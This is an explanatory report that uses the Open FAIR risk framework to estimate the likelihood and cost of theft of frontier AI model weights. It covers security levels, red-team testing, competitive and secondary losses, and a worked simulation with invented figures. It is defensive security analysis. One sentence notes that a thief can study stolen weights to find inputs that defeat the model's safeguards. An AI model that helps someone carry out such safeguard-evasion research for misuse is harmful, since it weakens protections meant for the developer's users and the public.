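The speaker in *Security*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates that most frontier developers are finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, and that a few may have begun on SL4, but adds that none of this is public. RAND's view is compatible but less specific, saying that most frontier developers might already be implementing the measures of the lower levels. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that security varies across the industry and may be insufficient against sophisticated attackers. All three are judgements, presented without tests of any developer's defences.

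An analyst who accepts the speaker's estimate can turn it into an RS range. In the invented population of 10,000 attacker groups, a system that just meets the SL2 goal has an RS of 90, and one that just meets the SL3 goal has an RS of 99. A developer between the two levels might have an RS spread evenly from 90 to 99. OC3 groups occupy the same percentiles, so the developer's vulnerability to them is 50%. OC4 groups rank above 99, so its vulnerability to them is 100%.

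The 100% is partly a product of the method. In FAIR's comparison, an attacker at 99.1 always beats an RS of 99. Real operations can fail for reasons unrelated to the attacker's rank, for example when a routine software update closes the route an intruder was using. RAND's definitions allow for this by using "likely" and "most". For attackers that clearly outrank the controls, it is probably better to estimate vulnerability directly, for example with a range from an expert who has seen similar operations, than to compare percentiles.

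### What red-team tests can show

In a red-team test, people authorised by the developer try to break in as an attacker would. The Open Group lists penetration tests, which are similar, among the sources of data on how well controls work, and notes that some also show how well an organisation responds to an attack.

If a small team reaches the weights in a test, that is strong evidence that attackers of similar strength can do so too until the developer closes the route. An analyst who had assumed a high RS has to lower that estimate.

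A failed test is weaker evidence than a successful one, even if the testers are exactly as capable as the attacker. If vulnerability is 10%, ten independent tests would all fail 35% of the time, and it takes 29 tests to bring that chance below 5%. No developer is likely to pay for 29 full campaigns against the same defences, and the defences would change in the meantime.

Testers are also much weaker than a state. Five testers working for a month supply five person-months of labour. Under RAND's tiers, an OC3 operation has at most about 60 person-months (taking "several months" as six), an OC4 operation 1,200, and an OC5 operation 36,000 (taking "several years" as three). An OC4 operation of that size has 240 times the labour of the test, not counting its tools and existing access.

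The developer can narrow this gap by giving testers information that a state would find out for itself, so that they don't have to spend months learning it. RAND's SL3 measures include an elite outside team with substantial funding and access to the system's design and code. For SL4, RAND adds people with experience of dealing with intelligence agencies, as well as automated and manual attempts to get the weights out. Anthropic's 2024 plans, which the company called non-binding, included outside teams that would simulate insider threats and compromised software suppliers.

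Some attack routes are hard to test at any budget. Testers can't lawfully threaten an engineer's family, bribe staff at a supplier that hasn't agreed to take part, or tap a telephone network. RAND's experts disagreed a lot about these kinds of attack, so testing helps least where expert opinion is least reliable. A developer with clean test results could reasonably narrow its RS range against criminals who break in through software, but it should leave its range against states nearly as wide as before.

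### Fragile and unstable results

A developer's LEF can be low because a single control stops many attempts, which The Open Group labels "fragile", or only because few attempts occur, which it labels "unstable". Without these labels, a decision-maker who saw the low LEF might feel safer than they should. The figures below are invented.

| | Fragile | Unstable |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | Criminal groups | Engineers with direct access |
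| Attempts per year | 20 | 0.125 |
| Vulnerability | 0.5% | 80% |
| Thefts per year | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| What could change | The one effective control fails, and vulnerability rises to 40% | Attempts rise to one a year |
| Thefts per year after the change | 8 | 0.8 |

For model weights, a fragile result might depend entirely on the login system in front of the servers. The remedy is to add a layer that doesn't fail for the same reason, which is the purpose of RAND's independent layers.

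The Open Group's example of an unstable result is the risk from rogue database administrators. In most organisations, few administrators would steal, but little would stop one who tried. The same is true of researchers who can copy weights freely. More deterrence would lower the estimated frequency further but leave the result just as unstable. To make it more stable, the developer has to raise its resistance, for instance by requiring a second person to approve any copy.

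O-RA describes the unstable case as one with no preventive controls, and no frontier developer would say it has none. But RS depends on the attacker. If an OC5 operation can defeat every control a developer has, that scenario is unstable however much the developer has spent on security. The same developer's result for criminals might be fragile, so each scenario needs its own label. The label also has to be reported with the number, because The Open Group warns that converting the results into ratings such as "low" or "high" loses both labels.

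## Loss magnitude, or what a theft costs and whom

Loss magnitude (LM) is the probable cost of one loss event to the primary stakeholder, which for stolen weights is the AI developer. The Open Group expresses it in money and as a distribution, because most losses involving information systems are small and a few are very large. It notes that organisations that measure their losses often include only what is easy to count, such as staff hours and new equipment. Those items are probably a small part of the cost of stolen weights.

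### Six forms of loss when the owner keeps the original

The Open Group sorts losses into six forms, and many of its examples involve something that breaks, stops or disappears. Copying weights leaves the developer's model running, which changes what belongs under each form.

| Form of loss | What The Open Group counts | When a thief copies weights |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity | Income lost, and wages paid, while the organisation can't work normally | Nothing, unless the developer takes the model offline to investigate |
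| Response | The cost of managing the event, such as investigators, lawyers and public relations | Finding and removing the intruder, and suing anyone who uses the copy |
| Replacement | The cost of replacing lost or damaged assets, or dismissed staff | Close to zero, apart from tampered servers or a dismissed engineer |
| Fines and judgments | Penalties, damages and settlements | Penalties for failing in a duty to protect the weights, and claims by people harmed through the copy |
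| Competitive advantage | Future business lost because rivals have caught up | Customers and margin lost to whoever runs the copy |
| Reputation | Future business lost because outsiders think less of the organisation | Lost contracts, wary partners and more expensive capital |

Productivity loss depends on how the developer responds to the theft. A developer that earns a margin of $2 billion a month and switches its model off for three days gives up about $200 million. Some customers may wait and buy later, and The Open Group tells analysts to leave that delayed revenue out of the loss.

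The developer still has the weights after a theft, so replacement cost is near zero unless the thief also destroys the originals and every backup. Training cost is a poor measure of the loss because the developer doesn't have to spend that money again, although it is often the only figure the public knows. Suppose a developer spent $1 billion on each of two models. One is a month old and leads the market, and the other is two years old and worse than models anyone can download. Theft of the new model could cost the developer billions in lost business, while theft of the old one would cost it almost nothing. Training cost is more useful for estimating what a thief saves, which affects the probability of action.

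The FAIR Institute has a more detailed list of losses, called FAIR-MAM. Eager's *Customize FAIR-MAM for Your Most Accurate Cyber Loss Data* describes ten groups of costs with many subcategories. One group is proprietary data loss, and another is reputation loss, which includes market value, customer retention and employee churn. The detail helps an analyst remember items such as engineers who resign after a theft, but it also makes double counting easier. A company's market value falls partly because investors expect it to lose customers, so an analyst who adds the fall in value to the revenue lost with those customers counts some of the loss twice.

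### Primary and secondary loss

Primary loss is the developer's direct cost from the theft, and secondary loss is its cost when outsiders such as customers, regulators and investors react. The Open Group treats these outsiders as new threat agents once they act against the developer.

Outsiders don't always react, so the analyst multiplies the secondary loss by the chance that they will, the secondary loss event frequency (SLEF):

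Average loss = primary loss + SLEF × secondary loss magnitude

People outside the company can react to a theft only if they learn of it, so SLEF for weights depends heavily on whether the theft becomes known outside the company. If the chance of that is 60%, and 85% of the thefts that become known provoke a costly reaction, SLEF is 51%.

The developer doesn't fully control whether news of the theft gets out. The thief may publish the weights, an employee may talk to a journalist, or the law may require disclosure. FAIR Institute's *FAIR Materiality Assessment Model* explains that the US Securities and Exchange Commission requires the companies it regulates to report a cyber loss event within four business days of deciding that its impact is likely to be material, meaning important to investors. The rule may not cover a privately held developer, in which case listing its shares would raise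 its secondary loss event frequency (SLEF) even if its security stayed the same.

The Open Group usually expects competitive loss to be secondary, but accepts it as primary when the attacker causes it directly. A rival that steals the weights and sells the same service is taking the developer's customers itself, so the loss is primary. If criminals publish the weights and an unrelated company builds a service on them, the loss is secondary. The average loss is the same either way, as long as the analyst counts the loss once and includes the chance that nobody ever sells a service based on the copy.

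The type of thief also affects SLEF. According to The Open Group, malicious insiders have typically not caused large regulatory or reputational losses, because outsiders accept that trusted staff are very hard to guard against. An analyst could therefore lower SLEF in the insider scenario, but the observation is about information security in general, and a government that considers a model dangerous may be less forgiving.

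### The competitive loss

A simple model of the competitive loss has three inputs:

Competitive loss = monthly margin × months of lead lost × share of customers lost

Monthly margin is a month's revenue minus the cost of serving the customers who paid it. Revenue alone would overstate the loss, because the developer no longer spends chip time serving a customer who leaves. Months of lead lost is how much sooner the thief can offer a comparable model than it could have without the theft. The share of customers lost should be weighted by margin, since a few large customers may bring in more margin than many small ones.

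*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts Anthropic's annual recurring revenue, its current sales projected over a year, at more than $65 billion in August, or at least $5.4 billion a month. The example below uses an invented margin of 37% after the cost of serving customers, which would earn a developer of that size about $2 billion a month.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, provides evidence on the length of a lead. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines the results of many tests into one score for each model. The right comparison depends on which model the thief would otherwise have had. The table multiplies each gap by the illustrative $2 billion and a 20% loss of customers.

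| Thief, and the model it would otherwise have | Months of lead | Competitive loss |
|---|---|---|
| Another leading developer with its own next model | 1.6 | $0.6 billion |
| A company that relies on open-weight models, which anyone can download | 4 | $1.6 billion |
| A Chinese developer, at the average gap | 7 | $2.8 billion |
| A Chinese developer, at the widest gap since 2023 | 14 | $5.6 billion |

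The 1.6-month figure comes from The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, which reports Epoch AI's findings on how long each model kept the highest score. GPT-4 led for about a year, and no later model has led for much more than three months. The lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and the median model kept it for about seven weeks. The median is only a rough guide to how soon a particular rival catches up, since the next leader may be a third company.

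The best open-weight models have lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI also found that Chinese models have trailed US models by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

These gaps already include much of what rivals gain by distillation. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) mentions speculation that distillation explains the rapid progress of the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. It adds that foreign companies buy logs of other people's conversations with US models, which the US developers find hard to prevent. If these practices have helped, they have already narrowed the gap that Epoch AI measured, and subtracting their effect again would count it twice. If US developers stopped distillation,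 the gap would probably widen, and each theft of weights would cost them more.

The share of customers lost is the weakest of the three inputs. Cloutier and colleagues consider the open-weight models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the same coding and agent tasks that built Anthropic's revenue. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* notes that such models tend to be cheaper. Yet customers have kept paying for closed models. If they do so because closed models are a few months ahead, a thief offering an identical model at a lower price could attract many of them. If they are paying for reliability, support and a supplier they trust, few would switch to a service of doubtful origin, and a 20% loss of customers is too high an estimate.

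A developer can also lose margin without losing customers. If a developer with revenue of $5.4 billion a month cut prices by 10% to match a rival, it would lose $0.54 billion a month, more than the $0.4 billion it would lose if 20% of its customers left. The analyst should therefore treat the 20% as the share of margin lost for any reason.

### How quickly a stolen model loses value

The thief's copy stays as it was on the day of the theft while other models improve. Epoch AI found that the highest ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The best open-weight models have been about 8 points behind the best closed models in 2026. If open-weight models keep improving at 14 points a year, a thief who copies the best closed model on the day it becomes the leader, with an 8-point lead over them, will lose that lead in about seven months.

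| Months after the theft | Points ahead of the best open-weight model | Points behind the newest closed model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 5.7 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| 6 | 1.0 | 7.0 |

After about seven months, the stolen copy is no better than a model anyone can download for free. Epoch AI measured the lag of free models directly and found only four months, perhaps because the highest score rises in jumps rather than steadily. A third measure gives roughly eight and a half months, the time between OpenAI's releases of GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which are also roughly 8 points apart.

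The lag may be longer in practice than on public tests. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones, whose questions developers can't train on, and found that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would make a four-month lag nearly eight months. The analysis also notes that private tests could overstate the gap, because testers may run open models through outside hosting companies that degrade their performance.

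The lag also differs between skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page puts the lag in hacking ability at six to seven months as of October 2026, with GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model. The hacking lag is more relevant than the general lag for estimating what a criminal hacker gains from stolen weights.

A thief who needs three months to set up a service uses up nearly half of a seven-month advantage before getting its first customer. The share of customers lost should fall over time. If it starts at 20% and declines steadily to zero over six months, the average is 10%, which cuts the competitive loss in the example from $2.4 billion to $1.2 billion.

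The loss also depends on when the theft happens. Suppose a developer sells a model for 18 months and thieves are equally likely to copy it in any month. Open-weight models catch up after seven months, so about 61% of thefts would bring the thief little commercial advantage. An analyst who multiplies the frequency of all these thefts by the loss from an early one would greatly overstate the competitive loss. Separate estimates for new and old models would be more accurate.

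Some uses of the weights don't depend on having the best model. An attacker can study a stolen copy to find inputs that defeat the same model's safeguards in the developer's own service, and this remains useful for as long as the developer sells the model. A thief also gains extra time by taking a model before its release, or one that the developer never puts on general sale.

### Two illustrative cases

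All the amounts in the next table are invented. In the state case, a government steals the weights of a new model and passes them to companies that sell a competing service. The six-month lead is within the range of four to 14 months that Epoch AI found for Chinese models. In the criminal case, a group demands money for the weights but neither sells nor publishes them.

| | State | Criminal group |
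|---|---|---|
| Competitive loss | $2 billion × 6 × 20% = $2.4 billion | $0 |
| Response | $0.2 billion | $0.1 billion |
| Secondary loss | 50% × $0.8 billion = $0.4 billion | 50% × $0.8 billion = $0.4 billion |
| Average loss per theft | $3.0 billion | $0.5 billion |

The competitive loss makes up 80% of the state figure, and it depends on what the government does with the weights. If the government runs the model only inside its own agencies, the developer loses no customers to it and the average loss falls to $0.6 billion. If the developer also never discovers the theft, it has no response cost or secondary loss, so its loss is zero. The Open Group would class such a theft as a threat event until someone detects it. If the analyst has instead defined the loss event as the copying, the theft counts towards the loss event frequency, with a loss of zero. An analyst who thinks a state has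 an even chance of sharing the weights with companies should simulate both outcomes, because a single average of $1.8 billion would describe neither.

The criminal figure of $0.5 billion is also an average of two very different outcomes. The developer pays $0.1 billion in half of these thefts and $0.9 billion in the other half. The average is adequate for comparing the risk with the price of a security measure, but a finance director deciding how much cash to hold needs to see the $0.9 billion figure.

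The loss in the criminal case would also be much larger if the group published the weights after the developer refused to pay, because any company with enough chips could then offer the model. If the chance of publication is 10% and the competitive loss would be the same $2.4 billion, the average loss rises by $0.24 billion to $0.74 billion. A ransom would be a further cost, and paying it wouldn't ensure that the group deleted its copies.

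### What the thief can do with a copy

In the example, the competitive loss from a theft by the criminal group is zero because the group has little threat competence, the ability to exploit the weights after taking them.

A thief needs chips and engineers to use stolen weights. Loading a one-terabyte model takes at least seven AI chips if each holds 150 gigabytes (an illustrative figure). A small company or a well-funded criminal group could get that many, which is enough to run the model for its own purposes.

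Selling the model to the public costs far more. The illustrative developer spends $3.4 billion a month on serving its customers (its revenue minus its margin). A thief serving 20% of those customers just as efficiently would spend about $0.7 billion a month, or $4.1 billion over six months, and would need to find enough available chips. Only a large technology company or a state could consider this, so a 20% loss of customers is plausible only if the thief is one of these or if many companies use a published copy.

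A thief needs engineers to write software that splits the model across many chips and answers requests quickly. A thief who wants to improve the model or adapt it to a different task also needs people with research experience. A state can assign such people to the work, and a rival developer already employs them.

Criminals who want computing power often take it from others. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports findings by the security company Symantec on attackers who search the internet for unprotected AI models and use them to plan break-ins while the owners pay. A group that can do this has less use for stolen weights, which it would have to pay to host itself.

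The analyst should estimate the competence of the likely final user as well as that of the thief, because a criminal group with no chips can sell the weights to a company that has chips.

### Losses that come together

In the O-RA standard, The Open Group models the six forms of loss as statistically independent, meaning a high cost in one form does not make a high cost in another more likely. But The Open Group writes in the companion standard that the factors behind loss magnitude have complicated relationships that "defy simple calculation". For stolen weights, the independence assumption looks wrong in several places.

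Publicity is one cause that several losses can share. If newspapers report a theft, the developer is likely to face legal bills, regulators and worried customers at the same time. Suppose the $0.8 billion of secondary loss consists of $0.2 billion in fines, $0.2 billion in extra response costs and $0.4 billion in lost reputation, and that each has a 50% chance of occurring.

| | If the three are independent | If publicity causes all three |
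|---|---|---|
| Average secondary loss | $0.4 billion | $0.4 billion |
| Chance of no secondary loss | 12.5% | 50% |
| Chance of the full $0.8 billion | 12.5% | 50% |

The average is the same in both columns, but the worst outcome is four times as likely when publicity causes all three losses. O-RA partly allows for this, because an analyst can apply one SLEF to all the secondary losses together, which gives the right-hand column. An analyst who assigns a separate probability to each form of loss and draws them independently gets the left-hand column and understates the chance of a very bad year.

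Correlation between factors that the analyst multiplies is more serious because it also changes the average. The months of lead lost and the share of customers lost probably rise together, because a thief who would otherwise have been far behind has more to offer with the stolen model. Suppose two outcomes are equally likely. In one, the developer loses two months of lead and 5% of its customers, and in the other, ten months and 35%. The averages are six months and 20%, as in the state case, and multiplying them gives a loss of $2.4 billion. But the two outcomes cost $0.2 billion and $7.0 billion, so the true average is $3.6 billion, 50% higher.

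Losses can also overlap, because a customer who has already moved to the thief's cheaper service can't also leave over bad publicity. If the thief takes 20% of customers and publicity drives away 10% of those who remain, the developer loses 28% of its customers rather than 30%.

An analyst can account for most of the correlation between costs by simulating their common causes first. For each simulated theft, the simulation randomly determines whether the thief sells the model and whether the theft becomes public, then draws the costs from ranges that fit those outcomes. This requires a few more estimates, but they are easier to make than estimates of a correlation coefficient because they concern events that experts can picture.

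### A loss that cannot exceed the company

The Open Group warns that secondary losses can build on each other until an organisation fails, citing the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen in 2002. It defines an organisation's capacity for loss as the damage it can absorb while staying solvent. A limited company's shareholders have nothing more to lose beyond that point, because they are not normally liable for its debts.

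A developer worth $2 billion would thus lose at most $2 billion in the $3.0 billion state case, and the analyst would have to cap any simulated loss of $50 billion at the same amount. The developer would therefore report a lower risk than a competitor worth $100 billion with equally dangerous weights, and a purely financial analysis would justify less spending on protection. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. It also arises with companies that handle toxic chemicals, whose assets may be smaller than the damage a spill could do.

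### Harm to everyone else

A theft can hurt people other than the developer. A thief who runs the model privately escapes the developer's oversight, which can catch dangerous uses. According to CBS News, Anthropic disclosed that people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", and the company banned and reported accounts that misused its models.

The extra harm from a theft depends on what people can already do with free models. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped into working exploits, for roughly $1,000 each. Hackers who can already do this with a free model would gain only the stolen model's additional ability. With free models six to seven months behind in hacking ability, that might amount to half a year's head start. The head start would be longer in fields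 where free models are much further behind. More than 70 companies argued in a July letter, covered by CBS News, that open models help defenders find and repair flaws. A secretly stolen model offers less of this benefit because defenders don't have access to it.

A theft can also shift the balance between countries. If a state copies the leading US model, the average seven-month gap between US and Chinese models closes for a while, at least for whoever is allowed to use the copy. The gap opens again as US developers release new models, since a thief can learn fairly little from the weights about how to build the next one.

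Open FAIR does not count harm to outsiders or a shift in national advantage as a loss in itself. Under O-RA, analysts estimate secondary losses only as losses to the primary stakeholder, here the developer, and leave out the harm to the people whose reactions cause those losses. If criminals use a stolen model to cause $10 billion of damage to hospitals and banks, and the victims recover $100 million from the developer in court, the analyst enters $100 million. If the victims never learn which model the criminals used, the analyst enters nothing. A shift in national advantage counts only if a government fines the developer, restricts its business or stops buying from it.

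The rule is sensible for a company protecting its own money, and it gives one clear answer about who bears the loss. But it can change which security measures look worthwhile. Suppose each theft in the state case also carries a 5% chance of $100 billion of harm to others, or $5 billion on average, and a measure costing $50 million a year lowers the yearly probability of theft by one percentage point. The measure saves the developer 1% of $3.0 billion, or $30 million a year, so the developer should reject it. Including the harm to others, it saves 1% of $8.0 billion, or $80 million a year, and is worth buying.

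### Three ways to count the harm

An analyst who wants to include harm to others has at least three options.

| Option | What the analyst does | Cost in clarity |
|---|---|---|
| A government as primary stakeholder | Runs a second analysis of the same theft, with the government's losses | The government doesn't own the weights, and the two totals can't simply be added |
| A second ledger | Keeps the developer's estimate unchanged and lists harm to others beside it | Decision-makers have to weigh two figures of very different reliability |
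| Non-financial units | Measures some harms as probabilities, months or lives | Different units can't be added, or compared directly with the cost of a control |

Treating a government as the primary stakeholder stays closest to the structure of Open FAIR. The Open Group lists military secrets and secret alliances as sources of competitive advantage outside business. However, it defines the primary stakeholder as the party that owns or is accountable for the asset, and a government is neither unless it has formally taken responsibility for the weights. An analysis of the government's losses would also leave out people in other countries. Adding its total to the developer's would miscount payments such as fines, which are a loss to the developer and income to the government.

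Recording harm to others in a second ledger lets the analyst avoid arguing about who owns the weights. The analyst can use the same frequency for both ledgers and needs new estimates only of magnitude. The harm ledger also includes thefts that the developer never discovers, even if they cost the developer nothing. But the harm estimates might range from almost nothing to hundreds of billions of dollars, so if the analyst added the ledgers together, the least certain figure would dominate the total. The analyst also has to subtract any compensation the developer pays to victims, so that it isn't counted in both ledgers.

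The FAIR Institute allows non-financial units, which suit harms that are hard to price. For example, an analyst could report a 10% chance each year that a rival state gains seven months in AI development. Whatever the unit, the analyst must still decide whose harm counts. The FAIR Institute includes "the community" among its secondary stakeholders, but it derives secondary loss mostly from what such groups do in response to an event. An analyst who wants to count harm to a community that never reacts therefore has to say so in the scope of the analysis.

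The second ledger seems the best of these for a developer. The board can see the company's own loss, calculated by the published rules, next to the harm to others. It then has to decide how much of the company's money to spend on preventing that harm. Open FAIR has no factor for that decision, and an analyst who hid it inside a larger secondary loss would be making it for the board.

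## A worked estimate and the evidence on such estimates

This example uses two hypothetical thefts of the same model, one by criminals and one by a state, to show how O-RA's five stages fit together and which inputs determine the result. The asset is the complete weights of a new model, the primary stakeholder is its developer, and the analysis covers one year. All the inputs are invented.

The estimate uses the same two scenarios that illustrated loss magnitude. In one, outside criminals steal the weights and demand money for them. In the other, a state steals the weights and passes them to companies selling a competing service. Each scenario covers a whole threat community, so more than one group or state could succeed in the same year.

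### Frequency and loss

The analyst estimates TEF directly, at 0.5 campaigns per year for criminals and 0.3 for states. The developer has no record of past thefts, so the analyst estimates vulnerability by comparing TCap with RS.

Both attackers face the same defences, with an RS spread evenly from 80 to 95. The Open Group recommends an even spread, called a uniform distribution, when the analyst knows the minimum and maximum but not which values in between are more likely. The criminals' TCap runs from 60 to 90, which gives the vulnerability of 1/9 worked out earlier. The states' TCap runs from 98 to 100, which is always higher than the RS, so their vulnerability is 1. This is an upper limit, because real campaigns sometimes fail through bad luck.

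| | Criminals | States |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigns per year (TEF) | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Threat capability | 60 to 90 | 98 to 100 |
| Resistance strength | 80 to 95 | 80 to 95 |
| Vulnerability | 1/9 | 1 |
| Thefts per year (LEF) | 0.056 | 0.3 |
| Chance of at least one theft in the year | 5.4% | 26% |
| Average loss per theft | $0.5 billion | $3.0 billion |
| Average loss per year | $28 million | $0.9 billion |

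The chances of theft come from 1 − e^(−LEF), and the losses per theft are the averages worked out earlier.

The analyst also needs to know how widely losses vary around the average. The Open Group suggests a lognormal distribution for losses with a "fat tail", meaning a small chance of a very large loss. The parameter sigma sets the distribution's spread. With a sigma of 1, the median is the average times e^(−0.5), so the median state theft costs $1.8 billion. Nine in ten state thefts cost between $0.35 billion and $9.4 billion.

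### Running the simulation

For the state scenario, the computer simulates one year as follows:

1. Draw the number of campaigns from a Poisson distribution with an average of 0.3. About 74% of simulated years have none.
2. Draw one value of RS between 80 and 95 for all of the year's campaigns.
3. Draw a TCap between 98 and 100 for each campaign.
4. Count a theft whenever TCap is higher than RS.
5. Draw a loss from the lognormal distribution for each theft.
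6. Add up the year's losses.
7. Repeat steps 1 to 6 100,000 times and sort the yearly totals.

The criminal scenario uses the same steps with its own inputs. Drawing RS once a year lowers the chance of a criminal theft very slightly, to 5.3%, because some simulated years have several campaigns against the same weak defences. With 100,000 simulated years, the result varies randomly by about 0.1 percentage points, far less than the uncertainty in any input.

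An analyst doesn't need special software for this. TechTarget's *Using the FAIR model to quantify cyber-risk* lists two free options: The Open Group's Excel spreadsheet analysis tool and FAIR-U, a training application that handles one scenario at a time.

| Result for one year | Criminals | States |
|---|---|---|
| No theft | 95% | 74% |
| A theft costing more than $1 billion | 0.6% | 20% |
| A theft costing more than $3 billion | 0.06% | 9% |
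| A theft costing more than $10 billion | Below 0.01% | 1.3% |

Under the lognormal distribution, about 73% of state thefts cost more than $1 billion. Thefts that large therefore occur an average of 0.3 × 0.73 = 0.22 times a year, and the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − e^(−0.22), or about 20%. If sigma were 1.5 and the average loss stayed at $3.0 billion, the chance would fall to 14%, because a few enormous losses would make up more of the average and the typical theft would cost less.

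An analyst who reports a single number has to choose it carefully. The most likely yearly loss is zero in both scenarios. The states' average of $0.9 billion matches the loss in hardly any year, because the loss is usually either zero or at least a billion dollars. The average also counts every theft in full. If a second state's theft in the same year cost the developer nothing extra, the average would be about $0.8 billion.

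Under The Open Group's rules, a product should have no more significant digits than its least precise input. The criminals' TEF of 0.5 has one significant digit, so the analyst should report the $28 million loss estimated for their scenario as $30 million. Converting the results into words loses much more precision. The Open Group's example scale labels any average yearly loss above $10 million "severe", so both scenarios would get the same label even though the loss in the state scenario is about 30 times as large.

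### What better controls would save

In O-RA's last stage, the analyst changes the inputs that new controls would affect and runs the simulation again. Suppose the developer can choose between two security upgrades. The smaller one raises RS to between 95 and 99.5, and the larger one raises it to between 99 and 99.9. In the invented population of 10,000 attacker groups used earlier, an RS of 99 just meets RAND's goal for SL3, and meeting the goal for SL4 would require 99.95.

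| Resistance strength | Criminals' vulnerability | States' vulnerability | Chance of a state theft in the year | Average yearly loss, both scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 to 95 (today) | 1/9 | 1 | 26% | $0.93 billion |
| 95 to 99.5 | 0 | 0.875 | 23% | $0.79 billion |
| 99 to 99.9 | 0 | 0.275 | 7.9% | $0.25 billion |

Both upgrades eliminate the criminal risk, because no criminal in the scenario ranks above 90. The states' vulnerability after the smaller upgrade has two parts:

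- RS is below 98 in two thirds of draws, and the state always wins.
- RS is between 98 and 99.5 in the other third. It averages 98.75 there, which leaves 1.25 of TCap's 2 points above it, so the state wins 62.5% of the time.

Vulnerability = 2/3 + 1/3 × 0.625 = 0.875

After the larger upgrade, RS averages 99.45. Only 0.55 of TCap's 2 points lie above that, so vulnerability is 0.55 / 2 = 0.275.

The smaller upgrade therefore barely affects the states, whose LEF is still 0.3 a year to one significant digit. The larger upgrade would save another $540 million a year, but the middle of its RS range is only 2.2 percentile points higher. That is a difference of 220 groups out of 10,000 in the invented population, and no analyst could tell a real RS of 97 from one of 99.

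### Which inputs matter most

The states' TCap range is just as uncertain. An analyst could defend any of the ranges in the next table for "a capable state", and each gives a different vulnerability after an upgrade.

| States' assumed TCap | Vulnerability after the smaller upgrade | Vulnerability after the larger upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| 95 to 100 | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| 98 to 100 | 0.875 | 0.275 |
| 99 to 100 | 0.97 | 0.55 |
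| 99.95 to 100 | 1 | 1 |

Raising the bottom of the range from 98 to 99 doubles the estimated risk after the larger upgrade. Raising it to 99.95, so that the range includes only the five OC5 groups in the invented population, removes the upgrade's entire benefit against states.

The range assumed for the states' TCap can reverse a spending decision. Suppose the smaller upgrade costs $100 million a year. If the states' TCap runs from 98 to 100, the upgrade saves $28 million in criminal losses and about $113 million in state losses, so the developer should buy it. If the range starts at 99.5, the upgrade saves only the $28 million, and the developer should reject it. In the first case, four fifths of the estimated benefit comes from overlaps of a point or less between two ranges that nobody can check.

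To rank the inputs, the analyst can vary one at a time and record how far the states' average yearly loss moves.

| Input and the range tried | Yearly loss with today's controls | Yearly loss after the larger upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| TEF, from 0.1 to 1 campaign a year | $0.3 billion to $3.0 billion | $0.08 billion to $0.83 billion |
| Loss per theft, from $0.6 billion to $6.2 billion | $0.18 billion to $1.9 billion | $0.05 billion to $0.51 billion |
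| TCap, from 95–100 to 99.95–100 | $0.9 billion throughout | $0.10 billion to $0.90 billion |
| Bottom of the RS range, from 70 to 90 today, or from 98 to 99.5 after the upgrade | $0.9 billion throughout | $0.14 billion to $0.47 billion |

The low estimate of loss per theft assumes the government keeps the model inside its own agencies. The high estimate assumes a 14-month lead, the widest gap Epoch AI found for Chinese models.

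With today's controls, TEF has the largest effect, followed by loss per theft. TCap and RS have no effect, because every state defeats the controls at every value tried. After the larger upgrade, TCap has the largest effect, closely followed by TEF, then loss per theft and RS. The order depends partly on the ranges tried, but the result for states depends mainly on how often they try and, once the defences are good, on how TCap compares with RS near the top of the percentile scale.

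Of these two, TEF is the better one to research, because a developer can look for failed campaigns and ask its government what it knows. No comparable evidence exists about whether a service ranks at 98.5 or 99.5.

The estimate for the criminal scenario is easier to improve. Lowering the bottom of the RS range from 80 to 75 raises the average yearly loss from $28 million to $47 million, and raising it to 85 reduces the loss to $10 million. The developer can get better information about this input by paying for red-team tests, which can show how weak the controls might be.

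Analysts will probably disagree about states' TEF. When analysts disagree, The Open Group suggests that they check whether they have made different assumptions, go down a level in the tree, or run separate analyses. Going down a level doesn't help much here, because contact frequency and probability of action are no better known than TEF, so that leaves separate analyses. If one analyst expects a state campaign every year and another expects one every ten years, the chance of theft this year with today's controls is 63% on the first estimate and 9.5% on the second.

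### How accurate such estimates have been

Researchers have mostly compared FAIR with other risk assessment methods by what each method covers, but a method can cover every step and still produce wrong forecasts. FAIR does well on estimation in these comparisons because few other methods give detailed instructions for estimating probabilities.

FAIR's usual calculation combines Monte Carlo simulation with statistical approximations. In a 2020 article in *Computers & Security*, Wang, Neil and Fenton tried to improve it by rebuilding FAIR as a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities that can represent factors that depend on each other. This would help with such factors, but the analyst would still have to judge whether a state's TCap starts at 98 or 99.5. Peters and Eian (2026) similarly point out in *A Framework to Quantify the Probability of Future Cyber Loss Events* that the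 Bayesian version still needs inputs for each scenario that may be unavailable or hard to check.

### Agreement between analysts

If two competent analysts given the same facts produce very different estimates, at least one estimate is badly wrong. There is little evidence on how often this happens. *Risk variance* (Kurowski and Schunck, 2022) reports interviews with nine decision-makers at different organisations, but excludes one, a consultant, whose answers did not concern a specific company. The other eight had all seen risk assessments vary for reasons such as the assessor's profession, personality or attitude to risk. One said that people look at a contract's risk differently when the sales department calls it a "must win".

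The variation appeared both in companies that used numbers and in those that used categories, which suggests that putting a figure on a risk doesn't remove the assessor's influence. However, the interviewees came from a single industry association, and the study did not measure how far the assessments differed. Kurowski and Schunck include FAIR among the methods that ignore the assessor's traits, but they did not test it.

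A closer parallel to the weights estimate is Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They modelled nine kinds of cyberattack to see how much AI helps the attacker. Their four factors are almost the same as FAIR's:

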